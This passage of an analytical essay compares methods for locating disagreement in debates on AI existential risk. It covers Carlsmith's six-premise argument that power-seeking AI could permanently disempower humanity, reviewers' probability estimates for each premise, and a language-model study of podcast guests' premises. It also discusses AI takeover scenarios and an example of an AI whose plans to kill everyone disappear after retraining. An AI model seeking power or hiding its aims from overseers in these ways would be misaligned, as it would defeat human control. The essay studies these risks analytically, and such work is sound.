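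A remark can also fit in two places on the map. When Ben says "we'll switch it off", he may mean that the AI won't resist, which is a claim about corrigibility, or that people will be willing to do without it, which is a claim about society's dependence on AI. The analyst can't determine from the map which he meant, but it does provide two candidates for his implicit premise, and someone who can reach Ben could ask him about both.

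Mitchell's complaint about distraction has no node, which agrees with the earlier verdict that it does not answer the motion. But a missing node is weak evidence by itself that a remark is irrelevant. LeCun's trust in careful builders had no node in 2019 either, and it plainly bears on whether AI will kill everyone. An analyst who finds no node for a remark has to work out whether the remark is irrelevant or the map is incomplete.

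Nobody seems to have coded a recorded debate onto the MTAIR map. The map has no record of who made each claim, when, or in reply to what, so this would have to be added. Two coders would also have to place the remarks independently, since the off switch example suggests that they would often choose different nodes. AMTAIR does not remove this work. The thesis says in its *Conclusion* that the method works best on well-structured academic arguments and that informal discussion remains difficult, and its *Discussion* advises caution with adversarial or politically contentious texts. The instructions to the language model also ask for the author's own causal model. A debate has at least two authors, so a program that followed those instructions on a transcript not separated by speaker could easily merge both sides into a single network and lose the disagreement.

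## Giving each premise a probability to locate the disagreement

A map of a debate shows which questions two people might disagree about, but not how much each question contributes to the gap between their conclusions. To measure that, an analyst can write the argument as a short list of premises, ask both people how probable each premise is, and compare their answers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) provides such a list, and a dozen reviewers have since published their own probabilities or comments on it.

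### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The argument runs as follows, with the short labels that the reviewers' form used and Carlsmith's probabilities:

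- Timelines, 65 percent. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
- Incentives, 80 percent. There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Alignment difficulty, 40 percent. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
- High-impact failures, 65 percent. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
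- Disempowerment, 40 percent. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- Catastrophe, 95 percent. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each percentage is the probability of a premise if all the ones above it are true. The 40 percent for disempowerment is therefore Carlsmith's estimate for a world where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. To get the probability that all six premises are true, he multiplies the percentages. Timelines and incentives together give 52 percent. Alignment difficulty lowers this to 21 percent, high-impact failures to 14, and disempowerment and catastrophe to about 5.

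Carlsmith does not put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he didn't say which premises he had revised. A change to alignment difficulty or disempowerment alone could have doubled the total, whereas raising any other single premise to certainty would multiply it by 1.54 at most. He may have revised one of those two a lot or several premises a little.

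Numbers on every premise also made the argument a convenient test case for AMTAIR, as Meyer explains in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*.

### Splitting the gap between two reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists overall probabilities from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares, who had moderated the chats between Ngo and Yudkowsky).

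Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written critically about the classic arguments for AI risk, both gave a number for every premise. Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 43.5 percent and Garfinkel's to 0.4 percent, so the totals differ by a factor of about 107. That factor is the product of the six ratios between their answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

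ln(total K / total G) = ln(p₁K / p₁G) + ln(p₂K / p₂G) + … + ln(p₆K / p₆G)

Here p₁K is Kokotajlo's probability for timelines, p₁G is Garfinkel's, and so on for the other premises. Each term divided by the sum is that premise's share of the gap. An analyst could instead replace Garfinkel's answers with Kokotajlo's one at a time and count the percentage points gained at each step, but those gains, unlike the logarithms, would depend on the order of the replacements.

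| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.57 | 0.94 | 20% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.12 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 1.61 | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.59 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 1.15 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.31 | 0.27 | 6% |
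| All six | 43.5% | 0.4% | 107 | 4.68 | 100%, apart from rounding |

Alignment difficulty accounts for the largest share of the gap, about a third. Incentives account for almost none of it, so these two would resolve little by debating whether companies will want such systems.

When the same arithmetic is applied to Garfinkel's and Carlsmith's probabilities, alignment difficulty accounts for 39 percent of the gap and timelines for 30 percent. The larger share corresponds to a real disagreement, which Garfinkel also named as the most important one in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He was not convinced that planning systems would tend to seek power. He argued that some failures are unnatural for a technology. It is easy to make exploding trousers by putting gunpowder in the pockets, for example, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident. He thought it an open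 question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing plane. Carlsmith liked the example but replied that power-seeking looks like a very natural failure for a system that plans, because power helps with almost any plan.

But closing the widest gap would not make the two reviewers agree. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's 75 percent for alignment difficulty, his total would rise from 0.4 to 2 percent. Even if he became certain of that premise, it would reach only 2.7 percent. Kokotajlo would reject the whole scenario if he learned that this premise, or any of the other five, was false. When a conclusion needs every premise, each one is a possible crux for somebody who accepts the conclusion, while a sceptic who doubts several may have no single crux.

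The reviews are also several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. If those advances have raised Garfinkel's probability for the timelines premise to Kokotajlo's 77 percent, his total is still only about 1 percent.

A premise can also have a negative share. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's on timelines (80 percent), incentives (90) and alignment difficulty (58), but lower on high-impact failures (25), disempowerment (5) and catastrophe (40). The medians multiply to 0.2 percent. Disempowerment accounts for 65 percent of the gap between that figure and Carlsmith's 5 percent, while the three premises they rated more probable than he did have a combined share of minus 22 percent. Someone who tried to persuade the superforecasters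 by explaining how hard alignment is would be arguing for a premise they already find more probable than Carlsmith does.

### Reviewers who questioned the premises

Garfinkel found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately. He could not tell what kind of event to imagine when asked about a trillion dollars of damage, which might come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a costly policy, and he would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly. If the two rows of the table are merged, the combined premise accounts for 37 percent of the gap between his estimate and Kokotajlo's, slightly more than alignment difficulty does. So which premise accounts for the largest share of the gap depends on where Carlsmith divided the argument.

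Garfinkel was also unsure what "disempowerment" covered. He wondered whether it included an AI that seized power and ruled like a benevolent dictator. Carlsmith, replying in the review, was inclined not to count this if people could still direct plenty of resources as they wished. Excluding such mild cases lowers the probability of disempowerment and raises the probability that disempowerment is a catastrophe. The overall probability stays the same, but part of the gap moves from one row to another. A reader who compares only the numbers can't tell that this part comes from a small dispute over the meaning of a word.

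*Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021) gives a clearer case. Leopold Aschenbrenner either copied Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures or happened to agree with them exactly. His other figures were 25 percent for timelines, 20 for disempowerment and 50 for catastrophe, for an overall probability of 0.5 percent. He expected people to stop a misaligned AI, much as rival states and companies keep one another in check, unless a single system leapt far ahead of the rest or many systems coordinated to deceive us.

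Carlsmith answered that the report assumed neither. No single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans collectively, and he feared that people could lose theirs to many competing AIs in the same way. At least part of the difference between 20 and 40 percent therefore came from imagining different events. Once Carlsmith had separated the two scenarios, the remaining question was whether people who can't build aligned APS systems can still hold their own against misaligned ones by using simpler AI, better cybersecurity and control over computer chips. Aschenbrenner was much more confident that they could. Carlsmith thought such advantages would probably be temporary, and he guessed that this was the main source of their disagreement. The form had no row for this question, so neither man's numbers would have shown that they disagreed about it.

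Soares departed furthest from the form in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, using a version from the report's appendix whose three premises cover timelines, alignment difficulty, and everything from deployment to catastrophe. He gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Carlsmith's figures are 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. On a log scale, 55 percent of the gap comes from the last premise, 35 percent from alignment difficulty and 10 percent from timelines.

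These shares are less informative than they look. Soares says he substituted his own concept of dangerous AI for APS systems, which may explain some of the apparent disagreement. He also doesn't think alignment has to be especially hard for his 95 percent to be right, because he expects the people in charge to be so hurried and careless that moderate difficulty will be enough. For example, he can imagine developers who find an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stop appearing, and carry on. Carlsmith thought such a discovery would cause much more alarm, and suggested that he and Soares turn their views of the world's competence into specific predictions.

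Competence affects every premise after incentives, so one disagreement about it would show up as several. Carlsmith thought instead that he gave more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities on many separate matters, and that these differences added up. Each premise's share of the disagreement would be the same under either explanation. The Alignment Newsletter similarly complains that Soares's argument about timelines is structured so differently from the report's that it is hard to extract a more concrete disagreement. A program has even less information to use. In the Analytica model described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a few results are blank because reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's premises. The model's median for the reviewers is 9.15 percent, but a blank doesn't show why a reviewer rejected the question.

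### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

One objection to this method is that it invites what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so the more premises an argument has, the lower its overall probability will be. Somebody who never goes above 90 percent can't give an argument with six premises more than 53 percent, or one with ten more than 35 percent. A commenter on the published reviews pointed out that one could keep inventing conditions, such as that empty space has not collapsed into a different physical state in the meantime. Ten of these at a cautious 99 percent each would lower the overall probability by about a tenth without adding any information about AI.

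The product can also be too low because the conclusion may be true even when a premise is false. For instance, developers might accidentally release a misaligned system that never looked attractive to deploy. Carlsmith says his product is therefore strictly a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares gave them more weight and considered even his own 77 percent a bit low.

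Carlsmith's main reply is that some events do require many things to happen, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly can easily overlook them. Using fewer premises has the same drawback. As a check, he wrote the shorter version that Soares used, and versions that ask for the probability that things go well. Their results all agree with the original's, but this is weak evidence, because he tried to make them consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He says the exercise probably doesn't remove much of the bias.

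The reviewers are a better check, since some of them also had an overall view. Garfinkel was surprised by his 0.4 percent and commented under the reviews that he would have guessed a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that multiplying had lowered his estimate, even if the argument does need all its steps. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiplied to 43.5 percent, but he gave an overall figure of 65 percent, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed from the total they would otherwise have given. Their aggregated total was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians, although a median of totals need not equal a product of medians.

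Both named reviewers therefore thought their products were too low. The products may still be right, because an unaided guess can be too high for the reason Carlsmith gives. But the choice of figure affects the diagnosis, because using the overall views of 65 and 2 percent instead of the products shrinks the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel by about a quarter on the logarithmic scale, and no row of the table accounts for the change.

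Soares objects to the structure itself. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe needs six things to happen, and survival needs only one of them to fail. Soares instead thinks survival needs a long list of things to go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs five things with a probability of 80 percent each. The chance of survival is then 33 percent, and the reluctance to go above 90 percent now lowers the estimated chance of survival instead of raising it. Participants in a workshop on the Analytica model agreed that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism but, according to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, did not think the solution was to replace it with one that leans towards pessimism.

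### Imagining that the earlier premises are true

Conditional probabilities are easy to misjudge because a person must imagine that the earlier premises are true and then work out what else would probably be true in that case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. In a competent world, high-impact failures have a probability of 10 percent, and if they happen, disempowerment also has a probability of 10 percent. In an incompetent world, both figures are 90 percent. A forecaster should therefore put high-impact failures at 50 percent. A forecaster who keeps the even odds on competence when judging disempowerment will put that at 50 percent too, and the chance of both at 25 percent. But failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage are strong evidence that the world is incompetent, so the correct figure for disempowerment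 is 82 percent, and the chance of both is 41 percent.

People who think the earlier premises are unlikely are the most tempted to make this mistake. Garfinkel put the probability that alignment is difficult at 15 percent, so to answer the later questions he had to imagine being wrong about the premise he doubted most. It is unclear how much else he should then doubt. Perhaps he should also trust the people building AI less, or perhaps alignment is hard for some narrow technical reason.

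Two people can also imagine different worlds when they read the same condition. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, so when he judged alignment difficulty he was presumably thinking mostly of the next decade or so. Garfinkel doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, so he was probably thinking of later decades, after more research on safety. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if general AI came after 2070. In the table, a third of the gap is assigned to alignment difficulty, but some of that may come from different timelines.

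### Supplying the numbers for a speaker

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel read the same report, answered questions with the same wording and the same date, gave a number every time, and could object to the questions in writing. A debate transcript rarely contains any of this. In the Munk Debate, Tegmark and LeCun indicated how large they thought the overall risk was, which doesn't show how likely they thought each premise was.

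An analyst who fills in the numbers for a speaker assumes the speaker would accept the list of premises. LeCun's view that nobody will build AI that isn't safe could lower the figure for incentives, alignment difficulty or high-impact failures, depending on what he thinks would stop people. The logarithms are also very sensitive to how small a number the analyst chooses for a small probability. If LeCun considers alignment difficulty negligible, the analyst might write 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The logarithms of those two numbers differ by 2.3, which is about half the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. If the analyst writes a flat "no" as zero, the gap between that speaker and anyone with a nonzero probability is infinite.

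The analyst could perhaps justify assigning Mitchell a low probability for the premise about timelines. The other five probabilities would be conditional on a world she considered remote, and she may have no opinion about most of it. Entering 50 percent wherever a speaker says nothing, as AMTAIR does for a yes-or-no question considered on its own, does not avoid the problem, because six such entries multiply to 1.6 percent. Someone who had said nothing at all would then have a definite and fairly low estimate of the risk, and splitting one premise into two would halve it.

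The analyst also assumes that the speaker's probability for the conclusion is the product of their probabilities for the premises, which was not quite true even of Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. An analyst who goes ahead anyway should try a range of numbers for each premise and check whether the same premise still accounts for the largest share of the gap. The order in the table above changes easily. If Garfinkel had written 30 percent for alignment difficulty instead of 15, disempowerment would account for the largest share and alignment difficulty would fall just behind timelines.

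## Extracting reasoning from hundreds of interviews with language models

Speakers hardly ever attach probabilities to their premises, but they do give reasons, and a long interview contains many of them. Collecting the reasons by hand is slow. Shapira, for example, spent five hours on a single debate.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to reconstruct what each guest argued about AI in episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman interviews scientists, executives, writers and politicians, typically for two to three hours. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, to find the premises on which they disagree. The first version of the paper appeared in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in September 2026. Both use mostly the same recordings, so the differences between them are also evidence about the method.

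### Five types of premise

Koçak and colleagues treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises, and they sort premises into five types. Ana and Ben's exchange has an example of each, if one counts what they left unstated:

- Factual: something is or was the case. "Nobody has lost control of a chess program."
- Forecast: something will happen, with no cause given. "Somebody will build an AI more intelligent than we are."
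- Causal: one thing produces, prevents or changes another. "An AI that nobody controls might kill everyone."
- Definitional: a word means something, or a thing belongs to a category. "Intelligent means better than people at nearly every task."
- Evaluative: something is good or bad. "Human extinction would be terrible."

A plus sign combines premises, an arrow (⇒) leads from premises to what they imply, and a caret (^) attaches a value judgement to a state of affairs. Ana's three premises, joined by plus signs, imply that an AI might cause human extinction, and a caret adds the judgement that this would be terrible.

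The first version uses the plus sign for both linked and convergent premises, so readers have to tell from context whether refuting one premise is enough to defeat the argument.

The types of disagreement matter to Koçak and colleagues because each suggests a remedy. Data can settle a dispute over facts, tests can settle one over causal beliefs, translation can clear up a difference in definitions, and a conflict of values calls for negotiation. But they concede in the first version of their paper that evidence will do little to settle some causal questions in the AI debate, such as whether the danger lies in human misuse or in advanced AI itself.

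### From recordings to chains

They call their system PEEL, for Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs. At almost every stage, two language models (the workers) do the same task without seeing each other's output. A third, the integrator, compares the results and accepts one, merges them or writes its own. In the first version the workers were DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the integrator was GPT-4.1, which could take in a whole transcript at once. The revision still pairs a DeepSeek model with a Claude model.

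According to the first version, the integrator divides each transcript into segments of 10 to 20 minutes. The workers summarise what the guest says in each segment about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out what Fridman says. The integrator evaluates these summaries against the full transcript and writes a final one. The models then use only this final summary to list the guest's conclusions and premises, tag each premise by type, and join the premises and conclusions into chains.

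The models also add implicit premises. This assumes that the speaker intends the argument to be coherent, but not that the speaker is honest.

The extraction produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, only 6 percent of which have more than one chain of premises behind them. Chains typically have four to seven premises, and the longest has 15. About 41 percent of all premises are factual and 28 percent causal. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models had to add at least one implicit premise. Speakers stated over 90 percent of their factual premises and forecasts aloud, but the models supplied a third of the causal premises and about 40 percent of the definitional and evaluative ones. Koçak and colleagues infer that speakers think their definitions and values are obvious, and add that the speakers may be wrong.

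Within a topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, with neither side relying much more than the other on forecasts or values. Pessimists used slightly more premises, an average of 5.9 per conclusion compared with 5.5 for optimists.

### Which opposed conclusions contradict each other

For the comparison, Koçak and colleagues chose three topics on which the podcast has plenty of speakers on both sides: existential risk, jobs, and human relationships, which includes chatbots as friends and lovers. The models had labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which makes 9,222 opposed pairs. In 40 of these, both conclusions came from the same speaker, since a person can be hopeful in one argument and gloomy in another. The remaining 9,182 pairs went through three steps:

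1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
2. Which premises collide? The models look for incompatible claims about the same proposition, one from each chain. A claim here can be a single premise, a combination of premises or an inference.
3. Which collisions are roots, and which are derivative, meaning that they would disappear if the speakers resolved another one? A pair can have several roots.

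The instructions also exclude mismatches of modality or condition. This should rule out a case where one speaker says AI could kill everyone and another says it probably won't, since both may be right.

On existential risk, 82 percent of the opposed pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on relationships. So on the latter two topics, most optimists and pessimists had reached compatible conclusions.

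The paper's appendix condenses the chains into a catalogue of 143 recurring arguments, which shows how this happens. Six speakers argue that AI companions relieve loneliness, and five argue that they will replace human partners. A chatbot could comfort an isolated widower and also keep a teenager from dating, so if one speaker from each group debated, probably neither would need to deny the other's points.

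The debate over existential risk has such cases too. Eight speakers on the optimistic side argue that AI has no will of its own and that the danger comes from people misusing it. Seven on the pessimistic side argue that AI will let a few organisations or states control everyone else. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* begins with LeCun saying he sees the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". The models put his conclusion on existential risk among the optimistic ones, but his greatest fear resembles the one those seven pessimists describe.

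### What the roots are made of

For the pairs that contradicted each other, the table shows the average share of each type among a pair's roots. The number in brackets is that type's share of all the premises in the two chains.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
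| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

If collisions occurred at random among the premises, the two numbers in each cell would be about the same. Facts make up 39 percent of the premises on existential risk but only 19 percent of the roots, so the two sides cite many facts but rarely disagree about them. Forecasts are more than twice as common among the roots as among the premises.

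There are fewer independent observations behind these percentages than the number of pairs suggests, because a single optimistic conclusion can appear in up to 106 pairs. To account for this, Koçak and colleagues resample the conclusions 2,000 times and recalculate the percentages. On existential risk, the excess of causal roots over causal premises is 11.5 percentage points (95 percent interval 6 to 17), and the excess of forecasts is 15 points (11 to 19). Both intervals exclude zero, although the method treats conclusions by the same speaker as independent.

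The finding about relationships is shakier. According to the abstract, values and definitions play a "distinctively larger role" in that debate. The raw shares fit this claim, with values making up 30 percent of the roots on relationships and 11 percent on existential risk. But people also mention values more when they talk about relationships. Compared with their shares of the premises, evaluative roots are overrepresented by 4 points (interval −9 to 17) and definitional roots by 6 points (interval −1 to 17). Values may be no more divisive in this debate than their frequency would suggest.

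On relationships, the paper pairs Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman does not dispute the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda reports, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner counts as the good she set out to measure. On jobs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will be concentrated and whether the labour market will correct itself without policy. They also disagree about two questions of value, including whether a transition that is beneficial on average justifies political action.

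### LeCun against Yampolskiy

For existential risk, the paper compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. They appeared 15 episodes apart. The models summed up LeCun's conclusion as saying that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. Three separate routes lead to it. One of them has four premises:

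- Anyone whom a manipulative AI tries to persuade will have an AI assistant at least as smart.
- The assistant will block the attack, much as a spam filter does.
- Throughout history, technological breakthroughs have called forth countermeasures.
- Breakthroughs in AI will spread through the industry quickly, so nobody will keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively an unsolvable problem in the long run, like building a perpetual motion machine. His argument has eight premises. Guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and (implicitly) nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Existential risks allow no second chance. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, never gives complete certainty. A system that modifies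 itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. AI systems will keep improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves. The other two premises compare the problem to perpetual motion.

The pair passed the first step, which is debatable given how the two conclusions are worded. Someone can believe that the risks of flying are manageable and also that nobody can guarantee there will never be another crash. The conclusions conflict only if Yampolskiy means more than that nobody can guarantee safety. He does, since Fridman introduces him as giving almost 100 percent odds that AI will eventually destroy civilisation. The verdict is therefore right, though a reader couldn't be sure of it from the two conclusions alone.

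Koçak and colleagues report that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They trace the disagreement to questions of forecast and cause, such as how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. On the first question, LeCun assumes that advanced AI will emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy assumes that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves.

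The study's own rule requires these two premises to be incompatible, so that no one could hold both. But one person can accept both LeCun's premise, that there will be no sudden leap, and Yampolskiy's, that the process will not stop, because a gradual process can also continue. To contradict LeCun here, Yampolskiy would have to predict a leap.

Yampolskiy's own words suggest otherwise. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the sentence behind his premise begins with the concession that "we may succeed and do good job with GPT-5, six, seven", then adds that the systems keep improving. He is describing a series of models, each somewhat better than the one before, but the chain keeps only the second half of his sentence. When Fridman then said that systems improve incrementally on the way to general AI, Yampolskiy did not object. Later he said that people could "definitely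 keep up for a while", though not indefinitely.

Yampolskiy also said that human-level AI might be only two years away, and LeCun may well disagree, but none of the eight premises includes a date. If Yampolskiy learned that progress would be slow and smooth, his argument would be just as strong, because it concerns what happens eventually. Gradual progress is plausibly a crux for LeCun, but Yampolskiy's argument doesn't dispute it, so a moderator who followed the paper's diagnosis could spend an hour on the speed of AI progress without addressing his case.

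Recoverability is a much better candidate for a real disagreement. Both men could probably accept this proposition as fairly worded: "However capable AI becomes, people will find and fix its dangerous flaws before one of them causes an irreversible disaster." LeCun's talk of guardrails and countermeasures commits him to something like it. Yampolskiy denies it, arguing that an attacker needs only one flaw and that the damage grows with the power of the system. The models did find this disagreement, but they listed a false one ahead of it.

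In the first version, the same pair had a single root, which the models classed as factual. LeCun held that "AI behavior can be controlled through design", and Yampolskiy held that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. These claims conflict once it is clear that LeCun's "AI" includes superintelligence. But Yampolskiy's premise is close to his conclusion, so the diagnosis amounts to saying that he thinks AI can't be controlled and LeCun thinks it can, which anyone who had heard the two interviews would already know.

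### How often the models agreed

Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed at each step of the comparison.

| Measure | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed on whether the conclusions contradict each other | 86.4% | 75.7% | 73.1% |
| Both workers found the conflict between premises | 74.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| They also located it at exactly the same place in the chains | 59.9% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
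| Same type, where the models' conflicts matched | 84.6% | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Both workers matched the final verdict on root or derivative | 72.5% | 80.0% | 86.5% |

If each of the three models had guessed at random, finding a contradiction as often as the final results do, all three would still have agreed on 56 percent of the pairs on existential risk, 30 percent on jobs and 43 percent on relationships. The actual agreement is about 0.69, 0.65 and 0.53 of the possible improvement over chance, which is respectable for existential risk and mediocre for relationships. Even these figures are probably too high, because the integrator could see the workers' answers.

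Koçak and colleagues attribute the drop from 74 to 60 percent to workers finding the same conflicts but anchoring them at different points in the chain. That is believable, and it does little harm when counting types, but it matters more for diagnosis. In the LeCun comparison, anchoring the conflict at "keeps improving" instead of "there is no second chance" turns a good diagnosis into a bad one.

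The same table shows that, of the two workers, DeepSeek found 77 percent of the conflicts on existential risk and Claude found 86 percent. If all these figures are shares of the final list, then about 11 percent of the conflicts on it came from the integrator alone.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Showing that they are right requires human checks, and the appendix reports checks from November 2025 and June 2026. The paper describes two coders who examined the chains of 30 speakers, and a note to the reliability table describes two independent reviewers who examined 200 chains. Neither reviewer found any invented content, and they accepted 196 of the 200 chains without reservation.

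That is an excellent result for the extraction, with two qualifications. First, the reviewers judged finished chains, and people are more likely to accept a finished answer than to produce the same one themselves. Second, the chains come from summaries, and a reviewer who compares a chain with its summary will notice an invented premise but not a concession that the summary or the chain left out.

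More importantly, the note gives this result for the extraction stage, and the table has no human figure for the three comparison steps. Yampolskiy's premise about systems that keep improving would pass any check on extraction, because he said it. The models then wrongly labeled it as contradicting LeCun's premise. To find out whether mistakes like the one in the first LeCun root are rare or common, someone would have to take a random sample of roots and check whether one person could hold both premises in each.

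### What changed between the versions

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions on existential risk | 82 | 209 |
| Opposed pairs that disagree, existential risk | 96% of 1,118 | 82% of 9,182 |
| Opposed pairs that disagree, jobs | 93% of 42 | 37% of 2,358 |
| Arguments with an implicit premise | 96% | 76% |
| Causal roots, existential risk | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast roots, existential risk | 27% | 26% |
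| Factual roots, existential risk | 19% | 19% |
| Definitional roots, existential risk | 17% | 4% |
| Evaluative roots, existential risk | 1% | 11% |

The first version covered 463 transcripts, up to April 2025, so the few dozen later episodes explain little of the change in results. The method also changed. The first version gave each conclusion one topic, whereas the revision allows several, with 3,215 topic assignments for 1,943 conclusions. The first version excluded pairs with compatible conclusions, but it defined disagreement to include conflicting beliefs among the supporting premises as well as incompatible conclusions. The revision counts a disagreement only when one speaker could not hold both conclusions. This may account for much of the fall, from 93 to 37 percent, in the share of optimist-pessimist pairs on jobs counted as disagreements, though the earlier figure rests on only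 42 pairs. The first version also gave each pair a single root, the earliest point where the two chains of reasoning diverge, whereas the revision allows several.

Even so, the shares of causal, forecast and factual roots on existential risk changed by at most three points. This close agreement between two rather different procedures is probably the paper's best evidence that disputes about AI and extinction are largely about mechanisms and predictions. Koçak and colleagues also note that the result matches the outcome of an adversarial collaboration, in which opposed experts spent months working through their differences.

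The shares for definitions and values did not hold up under the revision. With the first version, about one in six disagreements on existential risk were traced to a definition and almost none to a value. With the revised version, about one in 25 were traced to a definition and one in nine to a value. This method therefore can't yet give a stable estimate of how much of the debate is over the meaning of words.

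The method would tend to miss verbal disputes in any case, because a speaker who uses a word in an unusual sense often doesn't define it. Yampolskiy, an exception, told Fridman that people used to call a system AGI if it could do whatever a person can, that some now use the word for superintelligence, and that today's systems are already smarter than the average person if one averages over common human tasks. Another speaker might say that AGI is decades away without defining it. The models would then classify the disagreement over when AGI arrives as factual or forecast, although Chalmers's test would show that some of it was about the word.

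### Values that nobody states

Speakers leave many of their values unstated, so the 11 percent figure might understate how much values divide the two sides on existential risk. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers an unstated value wherever the argument needs one to be coherent, and includes it in the comparison with all the other premises. They can also point to the debate on relationships, where the same procedure traced 30 percent of the roots to values. One of the roots in the comparison of Kuyda and Huberman involves a value that the speaker never stated. If the method could not detect unstated values, it should have missed them there too.

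This is a good answer to the charge that the models can't find implicit values. They may still find only the blandest ones. In the first version, the models added to Yampolskiy's argument the premise that "Humanity being destroyed is bad", with a confidence of 100 out of 100. LeCun agrees with that, so it reveals no disagreement. Yet two people who both think extinction is bad can differ over how much risk of it to accept for new medicines, or how much the lives of people not yet born should count. A chain leaves out these questions if the argument doesn't need them. Adding only the premises an argument logically needs is a fair way to reconstruct one person's reasoning, but in a comparison it can make hidden values look more alike than they are.

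The five types may not cover every disagreement. In eleven cases, the models described a disagreement in terms outside the types, and Koçak and colleagues reassigned it by hand. The chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom differ over whether one can validly assign probabilities to such risks, which Koçak and colleagues classified as a disagreement about values. Altman and the archaeologist Ed Barnhart differ over whether some concerns crowd out attention to others, which is Mitchell's complaint about distraction in another setting. Koçak and colleagues classified this one under causes. Such labels are rare (31 of 21,524, including 20 that mixed two types), but the models had instructions to use the five types, so we can infer little from the count about how often speakers disagree over what counts as evidence or what deserves attention. Scarfe and Foster's quarrel with the Munk speakers was largely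 about those questions.

### Pairs without an exchange

Most of the speakers in these pairs never replied to each other. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that clarifications and concessions in a live exchange would resolve some divergences and create others. They describe the interviews as expert conversations, but one listed pair on existential risk consists of the film director Alex Garland and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and each of their conclusions counts as much as one of LeCun's.

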